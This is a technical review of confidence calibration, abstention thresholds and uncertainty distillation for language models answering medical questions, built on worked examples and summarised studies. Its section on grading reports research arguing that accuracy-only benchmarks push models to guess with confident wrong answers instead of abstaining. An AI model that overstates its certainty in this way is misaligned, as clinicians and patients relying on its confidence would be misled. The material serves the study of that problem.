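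Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, T, which may be too few. For Model B, again with two options, the best-fitting T is about 2.1, which lowers a confidence score of 0.99 to 0.899 and one of 0.91 to 0.751. At a threshold of 0.9, the system would then abstain on every question, although it is 95 per cent accurate on half of them.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can also change how questions rank by confidence. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.75 to the top drug and 0.083 to each of three others on one question, and 0.70 and 0.30 to two drugs and almost nothing to the rest on another. Setting T to 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The top probabilities become 0.50 and 0.60, so the first question now ranks below the second. A correction applied only to the confidence score, after the softmax, avoids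 this as long as it never reverses the order of two scores.

### Calibration and discrimination on clinical questions

The two properties come apart in real models as well. Testoni and Calixto took 145 questions from each of six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, and 940 questions from five less studied fields, such as occupational therapy and clinical laboratory science. They measured semantic entropy mainly with a sampling temperature of 0.6, which makes the sampled answers less varied, and repeated the experiment at 1.0. These are five of the ten models at 1.0:

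| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 77% | 0.898 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78% | 0.873 | 0.040 | 0.104 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.868 | 0.101 | 0.153 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 67% | 0.781 | 0.030 | 0.169 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 60% | 0.708 | 0.040 | 0.225 |

DeepSeek-R1-70B had the best AUROC of the ten models and the worst ECE, while Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B had the best ECE and the third-worst AUROC. Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral had the same ECE, but a threshold on the Llama model would be far more useful to a hospital because its uncertainty scores separate right answers from wrong ones much better. Testoni and Calixto did not apply temperature scaling because the models' output formats differ too much for a consistent correction. An order-preserving correction might well have removed much of the miscalibration in DeepSeek-R1-70B or Llama-3.2-3B,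 but it could not have raised Mixtral's AUROC.

Raising the sampling temperature had little effect on the ranking of most models, but DeepSeek-R1-70B lost both accuracy and calibration. A correction fitted at one temperature may therefore be wrong at another.

Stated confidence has similar problems in commercial models. Boie and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties, had each model answer in the role of an experienced physician, then sent the answer back and asked the model to rate it from 0 to 100. The figures below are averages over the specialties.

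| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.092 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy and fifth in calibration. The exact rank matters little, because third, fourth and fifth place differ by only 0.003, but Gemini trails GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by ten times that. Its ECE is almost as large as its error rate, as one would expect if it gave a confidence close to 100% on nearly every question. If so, a threshold of 0.9 would accept nearly every answer, and almost one in ten of them would be wrong.

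GPT-5-mini was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than GPT-5, but its ECE was almost 50% higher. A hospital that compared the two on accuracy alone would underestimate what it loses by choosing the smaller model.

A model that assigns 0.80 confidence to every answer and is right 90 per cent of the time has an ECE of 0.10 because it is underconfident. An ECE of 0.10 therefore does not imply that at least one answer in ten is confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues read it that way. Raising the threshold reduces confident errors but withholds more right answers, an effect they mistakenly attribute to lowering it.

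### How a good average hides a bad specialty

A model that states a confidence of 0.90 on 1,000 questions and gets 900 right has an ECE of 0, even if its accuracy varies by topic. For example, it might get 828 of 900 general questions right (92 per cent) but only 72 of 100 questions about drug doses in kidney disease. All the answers fall into the same bin, so the slight underconfidence on the general questions cancels the overconfidence on the kidney questions. The overall figures therefore don't show that users with kidney questions get a wrong answer 28 per cent of the time at a stated confidence of 90 per cent.

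Boie and colleagues found differences of this kind between real specialties. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.024 on 100 questions at a confidence of 0.90, because the number of right answers varies by chance. This noise could account for much of the skin figure but not the preventive medicine figure. The cause of the differences between specialties is less clear, since Boie and colleagues did not control for the difficulty or style of the questions.

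Discrimination also varies between specialties. Testoni and Calixto ran GPT-4.1 with semantic entropy and found similar accuracy in clinical psychology (94 per cent) and clinical laboratory science (93 per cent), but AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.71. The psychology set had only 106 questions, so its AUROC is based on about six errors and the true difference may be smaller. In speech-language pathology, GPT-4.1 got 31 per cent right, little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and its AUROC was 0.50. The ten open models got between 27 and 35 per cent right there. Because all these models do well elsewhere, the questions or the answer key may be partly at fault, but a real system would also meet subjects in which its confidence score carries no information.

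The type of question also matters within a specialty. Testoni and Calixto used Llama-3.1-70B to sort the questions into diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic tests, definitions, procedures and other, and its labels matched a person's on 94 of 100 checked questions. Definitions were the easiest type and procedures were among the hardest. Only Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B answered more than 70 per cent of the procedure questions correctly, but its calibration and discrimination on them were the worst of the models compared. A hospital that chose a model for procedure questions by accuracy would therefore have chosen the one whose confidence scores were least useful for deciding when to abstain.

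A more accurate model can also be worse calibrated within a single specialty. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered about 89 per cent of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B about 85 per cent, but Llama was better calibrated. The difference in Brier score was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05).

Neither team broke calibration down by patient group, such as age, sex or ethnicity. As in the kidney example, a group that makes up a tenth of the questions can have a much higher error rate without moving the average much. To check for this, a hospital would need enough labelled questions about each group. One hundred questions would be enough to detect a gap of 18 points, but not to reliably detect a gap of 3.

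### When the questions change

Calibration can also fail after deployment without any change to the model, as the kidney example shows. If a kidney clinic adopts the system and half of its questions are about kidney doses, the error rate at a stated confidence of 0.90 is 18 per cent, the average of 28 per cent for kidney-dose questions and 8 per cent for the rest. A correction fitted on the original mixture of questions would still leave the stated confidence at 0.90.

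New questions may also be harder in ways the confidence score doesn't reflect. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* is the best medical test of this among the studies here. Its benchmark, mARC-QA, has 100 multiple-choice questions that resemble familiar exam cases but contain a detail that rules out the familiar answer. In one, a patient takes an anticoagulant, which would normally suggest a possible brain bleed, but the patient was born without a brain. Others give a laboratory value near the usual treatment cut-off and a reason the cut-off doesn't apply.

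Five physicians averaged 66 per cent accuracy on the study's questions. The best language models scored lower: 52 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, 50 for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 48 for o1. The researchers asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days to vary the input without changing the medical problem, and used the agreement among the answers as the measure of confidence. All four models were overconfident, and their accuracy and Brier scores were much worse than on 254 ordinary clinical knowledge questions.

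A worse Brier score is, by itself, weak evidence of miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is 0.8 on every question has a Brier score of 0.16, and one whose confidence is 0.5 on every question has a score of 0.25, so the score worsens on harder questions even if the model remains calibrated. The study's reliability plots are stronger evidence because they plot accuracy against confidence and show that accuracy is lower than confidence.

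Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 answered nine correctly in at least 11 of 15 runs and eight incorrectly in at least 11. The study's term for these eight is "confidently incorrect", but a model could also be wrong in 11 runs by giving several different answers, and an agreement score would catch some of those cases.

Physicians wrote these questions to make models fail, so the results don't show how often such cases occur in a clinic, and newer models may do better. The results do show that good calibration on ordinary exam questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on unusual ones. Suppose engineers had used ordinary questions to correct Model A's score from 0.95 to 0.80, and the model then got only half of a run of unusual questions right. Its corrected score would still be 0.80. Keeping a threshold reliable under such changes requires additional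 assumptions or new labelled data.

### Does grading teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation for overconfidence. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, minimises NLL and so tends to produce calibrated probabilities. For Model A, lowering confidence from 0.95 to 0.80 reduces the NLL from 0.640 to 0.500, so an optimiser that can make this adjustment will make it. As evidence, the paper reprints OpenAI's plots for four-option questions, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred answers. Hospitals use models that have been through both stages.

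A calibrated pretrained model can still make errors. If a fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, follows no pattern and appears only once in the training text, the model will sometimes get it wrong. Later training could teach it to reply "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scoring discourages this, because it gives no credit for abstaining and so favours guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by such scores, so models continue to guess.

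One proposed remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering is then worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points.

The same four researchers tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version published in *Nature*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 4,326 general factual questions, not chosen for medicine, and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, so their guessing depends partly on the scoring rule they are given. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 when the prompt stated the rule and 0.05 when it did not. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points,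 all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had always abstained. A calibrated model that followed the rule would not have scored so low, because it would have answered only when its expected score was positive. Instructions alone did not remove the overconfidence, though years of selecting models for accuracy might still have caused it.

The grading argument explains some of the medical results better than others. In the study by Boie and colleagues, the models could not abstain and had to choose an option before stating their confidence. A benchmark that counts only right answers does not score that confidence, which may explain why developers had little reason to correct it. Such grading does not readily explain why GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the same accuracy, differed in ECE by 0.031, or why the models were so much worse calibrated in preventive medicine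 than on questions about skin. Kalai and colleagues also list other causes of error, including rare facts, models too weak for the task, mistakes in the training text and questions unlike those seen in training. The last of these fits mARC-QA well. On 53 of its 100 questions, models could choose to seek more information, and this earned full credit when it was correct. The models could have carried over a habit of committing to an answer from other tests, but fixation on a familiar pattern would produce the same mistakes.

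A practice shared by the whole field also cannot easily explain differences between models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species of microbe and could answer "NA" if they did not know the name. The share of made-up classifications ranged from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 92 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, the small model whose semantic entropy had discriminated so well on clinical questions. Recognising an invented name is a narrower skill than judging a diagnosis, but the range suggests that developers can train models not to guess even while accuracy benchmarks dominate. Doing so can lower a model's accuracy score. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher in accuracy than GPT-5-mini on the same factual questions, although it answers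 nearly all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

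## How a teacher's uncertainty is passed to a student model

The student learns to estimate the teacher's uncertainty from predictions collected once, on a fixed set of training questions. It can then estimate uncertainty for a new question in one pass, without repeated sampling. The main experiments used product reviews, trivia and general exam questions, so they don't show how well the method would work in medicine.

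### What a soft target adds to the correct answer

Suppose a teacher gives metformin a probability of 0.6, linagliptin 0.3 and glibenclamide 0.1. These numbers form a soft target. The answer key, "metformin", amounts to a hard target of 1, 0 and 0. If p_c is the target for option c and q_c is the student's probability, the loss for one question is the cross-entropy

L = −Σ p_c ln q_c.

If one student outputs 0.6/0.3/0.1 and another outputs 0.6/0.1/0.3, both have a hard-target loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, because that loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer. Their soft-target losses are 0.90 and 1.12, so training on the soft target can correct the second student, which wrongly treats glibenclamide as the main alternative to metformin.

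Each training step raises or lowers the student's score for an option in proportion to p_c − q_c, the target probability minus the student's probability. Suppose the student gives metformin 0.6, linagliptin 0.1 and glibenclamide 0.3. With the hard target, the differences are 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3, so the step raises metformin's score and lowers the other two. With the soft target, they are 0, 0.2 and −0.2, so the step leaves metformin's score unchanged, raises linagliptin's and lowers glibenclamide's.

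The hard-target loss also keeps falling as the student's confidence in metformin rises past 0.6 towards 1, whereas the soft-target loss is lowest at exactly 0.6/0.3/0.1. The student can learn the same uncertainty from hard targets if it is trained on many near-identical questions with different correct answers, but a soft target provides that information in a single question.

When a teacher is very confident, the student learns little from its smaller probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) set out the usual remedy of dividing both models' scores by a high temperature T during training. With T = 4, a teacher's probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 for three drugs become 0.56, 0.26 and 0.18, so the order of the two unlikely drugs now has a noticeable effect on the loss. After training, the student goes back to T = 1. If it has matched the teacher exactly, its probabilities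 are then 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 again. A high temperature in distillation therefore does not correct a teacher's overconfidence, as temperature scaling on a calibration set can.

The same method adds a small loss on the correct answers. A small student usually can't match the soft targets exactly, and it helps if its errors are in the direction of the correct answer. Raising the temperature T scales the soft-target gradients by about 1/T², which is a sixteenth at T = 4, so the method multiplies the soft-target loss by T² to keep the two losses balanced.

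### From many predictions to one target

When the teacher is a set of sampled answers, the share of samples giving each answer can serve as the soft target. For the diabetes question, the twenty samples give shares of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. If metformin's true share is 0.6, an estimate from k samples has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / k), which is 0.11 for 20 samples and 0.05 for 100. With a single sample, the standard error is 0.49 and the target is a hard label that names the wrong drug 40 per cent of the time.

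Developers often train a student language model on one answer per question, sampled from the teacher. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that this makes each student's answers less varied than the teacher's, while students from separate training runs still differ from one another. Both effects would be bad for abstention, because a student whose answers hardly vary looks certain, and if two hospitals trained their own students, those students might abstain on different questions.

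Cui and Pei studied the differences between students by training 1,000 students at each of several levels of teacher noise on a dataset of house prices. The variance between students grew in proportion to the noise for linear regression and faster for neural networks. Averaging k teacher responses per training example reduces the noise at a rate of 1/k.

### The softmax student and the Dirichlet student

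*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) compared a student that learns only the average of the teacher's predictions with one that also learns how widely they spread. It used two kinds of teacher. The Bayesian prompt ensemble gives one model the same task in about 10 to 20 wordings and weights each wording by its performance on a small labelled set. The Laplace teacher varies the model's weights instead. It starts with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training small matrices added to them. It then estimates how uncertain the added weights still are given the training data, and draws 10,000 plausible versions of them.

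Let prompt or version n have weight w_n and give class c a probability p_nc. The softmax student outputs ordinary probabilities q_c, and its loss is

L_softmax = −Σ_n w_n Σ_c p_nc ln q_c = −Σ_c p̄_c ln q_c,

where p̄_c is the teacher's weighted average for class c. The individual predictions drop out of the formula.

In the two earlier cases, the predictions for metformin and linagliptin average 0.5/0.5, whether every prediction is 0.5/0.5 or confident predictions contradict each other. The loss is −0.5 ln q_1 − 0.5 ln q_2 in both cases, so training cannot teach a softmax student to tell them apart.

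The Dirichlet student outputs a positive number α_c for each class. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a density to every possible set of probabilities p:

density(p) = [Γ(α0) / Π_c Γ(α_c)] × Π_c p_c^(α_c − 1).

Here α0 is the sum of the α_c, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The mean probability of class c is α_c/α0, and a larger α0 concentrates the density more tightly around that mean. With two classes, α values of (2, 2) and (50, 50) both give each class a mean probability of 0.5, but (50, 50) puts nearly all the density close to that mean.

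Training looks for the α values under which the teacher's individual predictions are most likely. The loss is the average negative log density:

L_Dirichlet = −[ln Γ(α0) − Σ_c ln Γ(α_c) + Σ_n w_n Σ_c (α_c − 1) ln p_nc].

The loss now takes the logarithm of each prediction before averaging, and the average differs between the two cases. At α = (50, 50), the loss is −2.07 if all the predictions are 0.5/0.5 and about 156 if they contradict each other. (It can be negative because a density can exceed 1.) At α = (1, 1), where the density is flat, the loss is 0 in both cases. The optimiser therefore raises α0 when the predictions agree and lowers it when they conflict.

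The student's uncertainty splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts as before, except that the aleatoric part is now the average entropy over the Dirichlet distribution,

aleatoric = −Σ_c (α_c/α0) × [ψ(α_c + 1) − ψ(α0 + 1)],

where ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. Applied to the two cases, the formulas give these values in nats:

| Teacher's predictions | Softmax student | Dirichlet student | Aleatoric, teacher and student | Epistemic, teacher and student |
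|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5/0.5 | 0.5/0.5 | α = (50, 50), for example | 0.693 and 0.688 | 0 and 0.005 |
| Half 0.99/0.01, half 0.01/0.99 | 0.5/0.5 | α close to (1, 1) | 0.056 and 0.500 | 0.637 and 0.193 |

The Dirichlet student can tell the cases apart, but it greatly understates the conflict. One reason is that Nemani and colleagues compute α_c as 1 + ln(1 + e^z) from the model's score z, so it is always above 1, and with two classes the epistemic part can't exceed 0.193. The best-fitting values for the conflicting predictions would be about 0.25 each, and even these would give an epistemic part of only 0.43. Nemani and colleagues list underestimated epistemic uncertainty among the limitations of their method. When all the predictions agree exactly, α0 can instead become too large, because the loss keeps falling as it grows. They tried several constraints on α0 to keep the student from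 becoming overconfident.

The Dirichlet loss needs a full set of probabilities from every teacher pass. If a pass yields only the answer "metformin", linagliptin has a probability of 0 in that pass, and the logarithm of 0 makes the loss infinite. The twenty sampled answers to the diabetes question could therefore train a softmax student, but they would need some smoothing to train a Dirichlet student.

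### How well the students matched their teachers

The experiments used Mistral 7B as both teacher and student. There were four tasks: classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, doing the same for sentences from film reviews (the SST2 dataset), finding spam among YouTube comments, and sorting Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics. Each training set had 10,000 texts, except the YouTube set, which had 1,100. The correct labels were used to decide when to stop training, but were not part of the loss. Training ended once the student's negative log-likelihood on those labels had not improved for five passes through the data.

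On the Yahoo test set, the Dirichlet student took 268 seconds and the prompt ensemble took 9,852, so the student was 36 times faster. On the other three datasets it was 11 to 17 times faster. The entire speedup comes from running the model once instead of once per prompt. The student has as many parameters as its teacher, so it wouldn't help a hospital that can't run a 7-billion-parameter model. Nemani and colleagues expect the method to work with other architectures, including when the teacher and student have different ones, but did not test this.

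The students were about as accurate as their teachers, or slightly better. Their calibration varied more, as the expected calibration errors show:

| Teacher | Dataset | Teacher's ECE | Dirichlet student's ECE | Softmax student's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt ensemble | Amazon | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Prompt ensemble | SST2 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| Prompt ensemble | YouTube | 0.031 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
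| Prompt ensemble | Yahoo | 0.194 | 0.042 | 0.123 |
| Laplace | Amazon | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Laplace | SST2 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Laplace | YouTube | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Laplace | Yahoo | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

The most impressive result is on Yahoo, where ECE fell from 0.194 for the teacher ensemble to 0.042 for the student. Copying can't explain this improvement, because a perfect copy of the ensemble would also have had an ECE of 0.194. Nemani and colleagues attribute it to side effects, such as early stopping and the restraining effect of the Dirichlet form. A side effect that helps on one dataset may do harm on another, and on YouTube the Dirichlet student's ECE was three times the ensemble's. The YouTube result also depended on the prompt. The student was given only the prompt that the ensemble weighted most heavily, and its ECE was 0.048 when it was given one of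 average weight instead.

The Laplace teacher was better calibrated on all four datasets, and its softmax student had a lower ECE than its Dirichlet student on three of them. These results give no strong reason to prefer the more complicated Dirichlet student if one needs only a calibrated top probability. The case for using it depends on whether its estimates of epistemic uncertainty are useful.

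The study's largest gap for abstention is that it doesn't report how well the students' uncertainty ranks right answers above wrong ones. Without that, one can't tell what selective risk a student would reach at a given coverage. Multiple-choice medical questions also differ from the study's tasks because option 2 can be a different drug in each question, whereas a label like "positive" means the same thing for every review.

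### Recognising unfamiliar text

Nemani and colleagues did report AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text. They trained the students only on Amazon reviews and tested whether uncertainty was higher on the other three datasets. AUROC here is the chance that a text from those datasets has higher uncertainty than an Amazon review.

| Unfamiliar data | Prompt ensemble | Dirichlet student | Softmax student |
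|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| YouTube | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Yahoo | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The perfect score on Yahoo follows trivially from the difference in the number of classes. Entropy can't exceed 0.69 nats with two classes, as for Amazon reviews, but it can reach ln 10 = 2.30 nats with Yahoo's ten topics, where the student averaged 2.16. The results for film reviews and YouTube comments don't have this flaw, and on those the Dirichlet student did better than both its teacher and the softmax student.

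However, it did so mostly through the wrong kind of uncertainty. A text unlike anything in the training data should raise epistemic uncertainty, but on the YouTube comments the student's epistemic uncertainty averaged 0.03 nats and its aleatoric uncertainty 0.57. Aleatoric uncertainty also separated the two datasets better, with an AUROC of 0.99 against 0.90 for epistemic uncertainty. A medical system that relied on this split would ask the patient for more detail when it should pass an unfamiliar question to a clinician.

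### Teaching a model to state its confidence

A student with one output per class can't write an answer in its own words. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, trained models to add a phrase such as "high confidence" to a generated answer. Each model is its own teacher:

1. Sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 labelled questions, and compute the share of samples that give each answer.
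2. Use the labels to convert shares into probabilities of being right, with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases.
3. Divide the probabilities into five equal ranges, from "very low" to "very high" confidence.
4. Fine-tune the model on its own answers with these phrases attached, including at most one wrong answer per question.

If 80 of the 100 samples agree on an answer, but such answers are right only 55 per cent of the time, the student learns to give them with "medium confidence". It therefore learns a corrected version of its own agreement score. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, leaving out the correction lowered the AUROC of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.784 to 0.680. A correction that preserves the order of the agreement scores can't change their AUROC, but it does change which confidence phrase each training example contains.

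Hager and colleagues compared the result with clustering 20 sampled answers by meaning and asking the original model for its confidence. They used SocialIQA and MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects.

| Model and questions | AUROC, distilled | AUROC, 20 samples | Accuracy, distilled | Accuracy, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.646 | 53.2% | 61.3% |
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.667 | 60.1% | 63.7% |
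| Llama-3.2-3B, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.601 | 65.3% | 68.5% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.603 | 71.2% | 72.1% |

The confidence phrase in a single answer from the distilled model separated right answers from wrong ones better than 20 samples did. Hager and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as small, but the Llama model lost eight points on MMLU, enough to matter in a hospital. They plot accuracy at each confidence level instead of reporting ECE, because the phrases have no exact numerical values. The phrases also limit the choice of threshold. "Very high confidence" covers everything from 0.8 to 1, so a hospital cannot set a threshold of 0.9.

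The method depends on labelled questions that the model has not seen before. Flan-T5, which had already been trained on the calibration questions, still learned useful phrases, but its token probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC (0.892, against 0.873 for the phrases). In a comparable model that had not seen the questions, the phrases had the higher AUROC (0.751, against 0.667 for the token probabilities). The need for unseen questions could be a problem in medicine, where many of the available labelled questions come from public exam sets that may have been in a model's pretraining data.

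### Predicting the spread of meanings

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate network as the student and left the language model unchanged. For each of 4,000 training questions, they sampled 32 answers and used an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The student takes the language model's hidden state at the last token of the question as input and predicts a mixture of normal distributions over these vectors. Training maximises the mixture's density at the 32 sampled answers.

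The uncertainty score is this mixture's order-2 Rényi entropy, which can be computed exactly. In the simpler case of three separate answers with probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, two randomly drawn answers agree with probability 0.60² + 0.35² + 0.05² = 0.485, so the entropy is −ln 0.485 = 0.72. The student computes its score before the language model produces an answer, so a system could abstain without generating one.

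Across seven language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was as follows:

| Method | Needed for each new question | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 answers | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | one pass | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Probe trained on semantic entropy | one pass | 0.759 | 0.628 |
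| Spread of the sampled meanings (the teacher) | 32 answers | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | one pass | 0.708 | 0.623 |

The student reproduced most of its teacher's performance and slightly outperformed it on TriviaQA. Phillips and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the teacher's score is zero whenever all 32 answers agree, even if they are wrong, while the student can still infer some uncertainty from similar questions. But the spread of meanings was a weaker signal than semantic entropy. Phillips and colleagues' method has the advantage of needing no correctness labels, but a plain probe trained on them beat the distilled student on both datasets, and such labels exist for medical exam questions.

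The predicted distribution can also be used to score a particular answer by the density it assigns to that answer. This score was very good at detecting answers that belonged to a different question, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.99, but its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was only 0.52 to 0.62. In medical use, it might flag a reply about vaccines to the diabetes question, but it would be a poor guide to whether metformin or linagliptin is correct.

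Phillips and colleagues found that the student's usefulness depended heavily on how closely its uncertainty tracked the teacher's, which varied between language models. They recommend measuring this match on held-out questions before deployment, and not using a student whose uncertainty fails to track the teacher's.

### Correcting the teacher first

A student that faithfully copies an overconfident teacher will be overconfident too. In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore change the teacher's probabilities before training the student on them. They first give the teacher extra training that rewards it for spreading probability across classes on examples that it gets wrong or that are hard for it. Then, where the teacher's top choice is still wrong, they move part of that choice's probability to the correct class.

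Suppose the teacher gives metformin 0.60, linagliptin 0.35 and glibenclamide 0.05, and the correct answer is linagliptin. The probability moved from metformin to linagliptin is the smaller of half of metformin's probability (0.30) and 0.7 times its lead over linagliptin (0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175). The new target puts linagliptin first at 0.525, with metformin at 0.425 and glibenclamide still at 0.05. This step uses the answer key, which carries risks when the student has no way of knowing the answer.

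In this study, the students were smaller than the teacher. The teacher was BERT, a language model from 2018 with 12 layers, and the smaller of two students had 4. The models classified customer requests, questions and news stories. The 4-layer student's accuracy averaged 92.5 per cent over five datasets, compared with 88.2 per cent after ordinary distillation. On Banking77, which has 77 types of request from bank customers, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.83 to 0.92.

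Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from datasets with 60 or more classes. On AG News, which has four, the new method scored 94.1 per cent and ordinary distillation scored 94.3. Multiple-choice medical questions also have about four options, so the method may help more with open-ended diagnosis.

Kim and colleagues say the method improves calibration, but their evidence mainly concerns wrong answers. On Banking77, the ECE over wrong answers was 0.28, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for three other distillation methods. Lower confidence always improves this measure, and a model with no confidence in any answer would score perfectly. Over all answers, the ECE was 0.36, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the other methods, because the student was far too unsure of its correct answers. Kim and colleagues argue that underconfidence is safer than overconfidence. But with a fixed threshold of 0.9, such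 a student would withhold many correct answers. Its good AUROC suggests that an order-preserving correction on a calibration set could fix most of the underconfidence.

### A medical case: reading heart scan reports

Yu, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs*, applied distillation to reports of cardiac magnetic resonance scans. Their system, CMR-EXTR, copies 52 items from a free-text report into a table rather than answering medical questions. The items include blood pressure, the volumes of the heart's chambers and the ejection fraction, which is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The teacher has 20 billion parameters and the student has 1 billion, small enough for a hospital to run offline.

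The teacher extracted 52 values one at a time from each training report, and people reviewed those with a confidence below 0.7, which were fewer than 1 per cent of the total. The student then learned to produce the whole table of 52 values at once. On 220 test reports, it got 99.65 per cent of the values right and the complete table right for 89.55 per cent of the reports. Without distillation, the same small model got 47.9 per cent of the values right.

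Distillation passes on the values but no uncertainty. A separate program computes the confidence in each value as the average of three scores:

- Plausibility compares the value v with a published mean μ and standard deviation σ for the measurement, using exp(−½ × ((v − μ) / 6σ)²).
- Stability measures the agreement among three runs of the model with slight randomness.
- Consistency checks the value against other values in the same report, using 22 formulas. For example, the ejection fraction should equal the stroke volume divided by the volume of the full ventricle.

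Suppose a report gives a stroke volume of 90 ml, a full volume of 150 ml and an ejection fraction of 60 per cent. The student writes 16 per cent in all three runs, so stability is 1. With an invented mean of 62 and standard deviation of 5, plausibility is 0.31, and consistency with the formula is also 0.31. The average is 0.54, so the value goes to a person for review.

To test the threshold of 0.7, Yu and colleagues checked 100 values below it and 100 above it. They found 42 errors below and one above, which is a strong separation, although one error in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent. They do not report how many values fall below 0.7 at test time. Only 0.35 per cent of all values in the student's test output were wrong, so if the 42 per cent error rate applies there too, at most about 0.8 per cent of values fall below the threshold, and reviewing them would take little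 work.

Two of the three scores depend on reference ranges and arithmetic that the diabetes question doesn't have, since no formula connects the choice of drug to the numbers in the question. The system extracts the values in one pass, but its confidence requires three runs because of the stability score.

Even a reliable extraction score is little help in judging whether the report itself is right. *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (2026) examined token-based and self-reported uncertainty as a language model extracted the degree of narrowing in 5,225 coronary vessels from the radiology reports of 1,045 patients. The uncertainty helped to identify vessels for which the model's reading of the report differed from the experts' reading, but not discordance in the clinical data themselves.

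## Why copying a teacher can make a student overconfident

Suppose a teacher model is given the question about the 74-year-old woman with her kidney result included, and correctly gives linagliptin a probability of 0.99. The student is trained on the version without the result. If it learns to copy the 0.99, it will also give linagliptin 0.99 for the next patient with the same description, who may have healthy kidneys and should then get metformin. A teacher that is given the answer key causes the same problem, because its high probability is based on information the student won't have when a doctor asks it a question.

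Most of the teachers described so far received the same questions as their students, so they had no such advantage. Some newer training methods deliberately give the teacher this advantage.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the teacher computes probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student therefore gets corrections on its own text, including its mistakes, whereas training on a fixed set of good answers never shows it how to continue after a bad start. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 among the language models whose developers have used the method.

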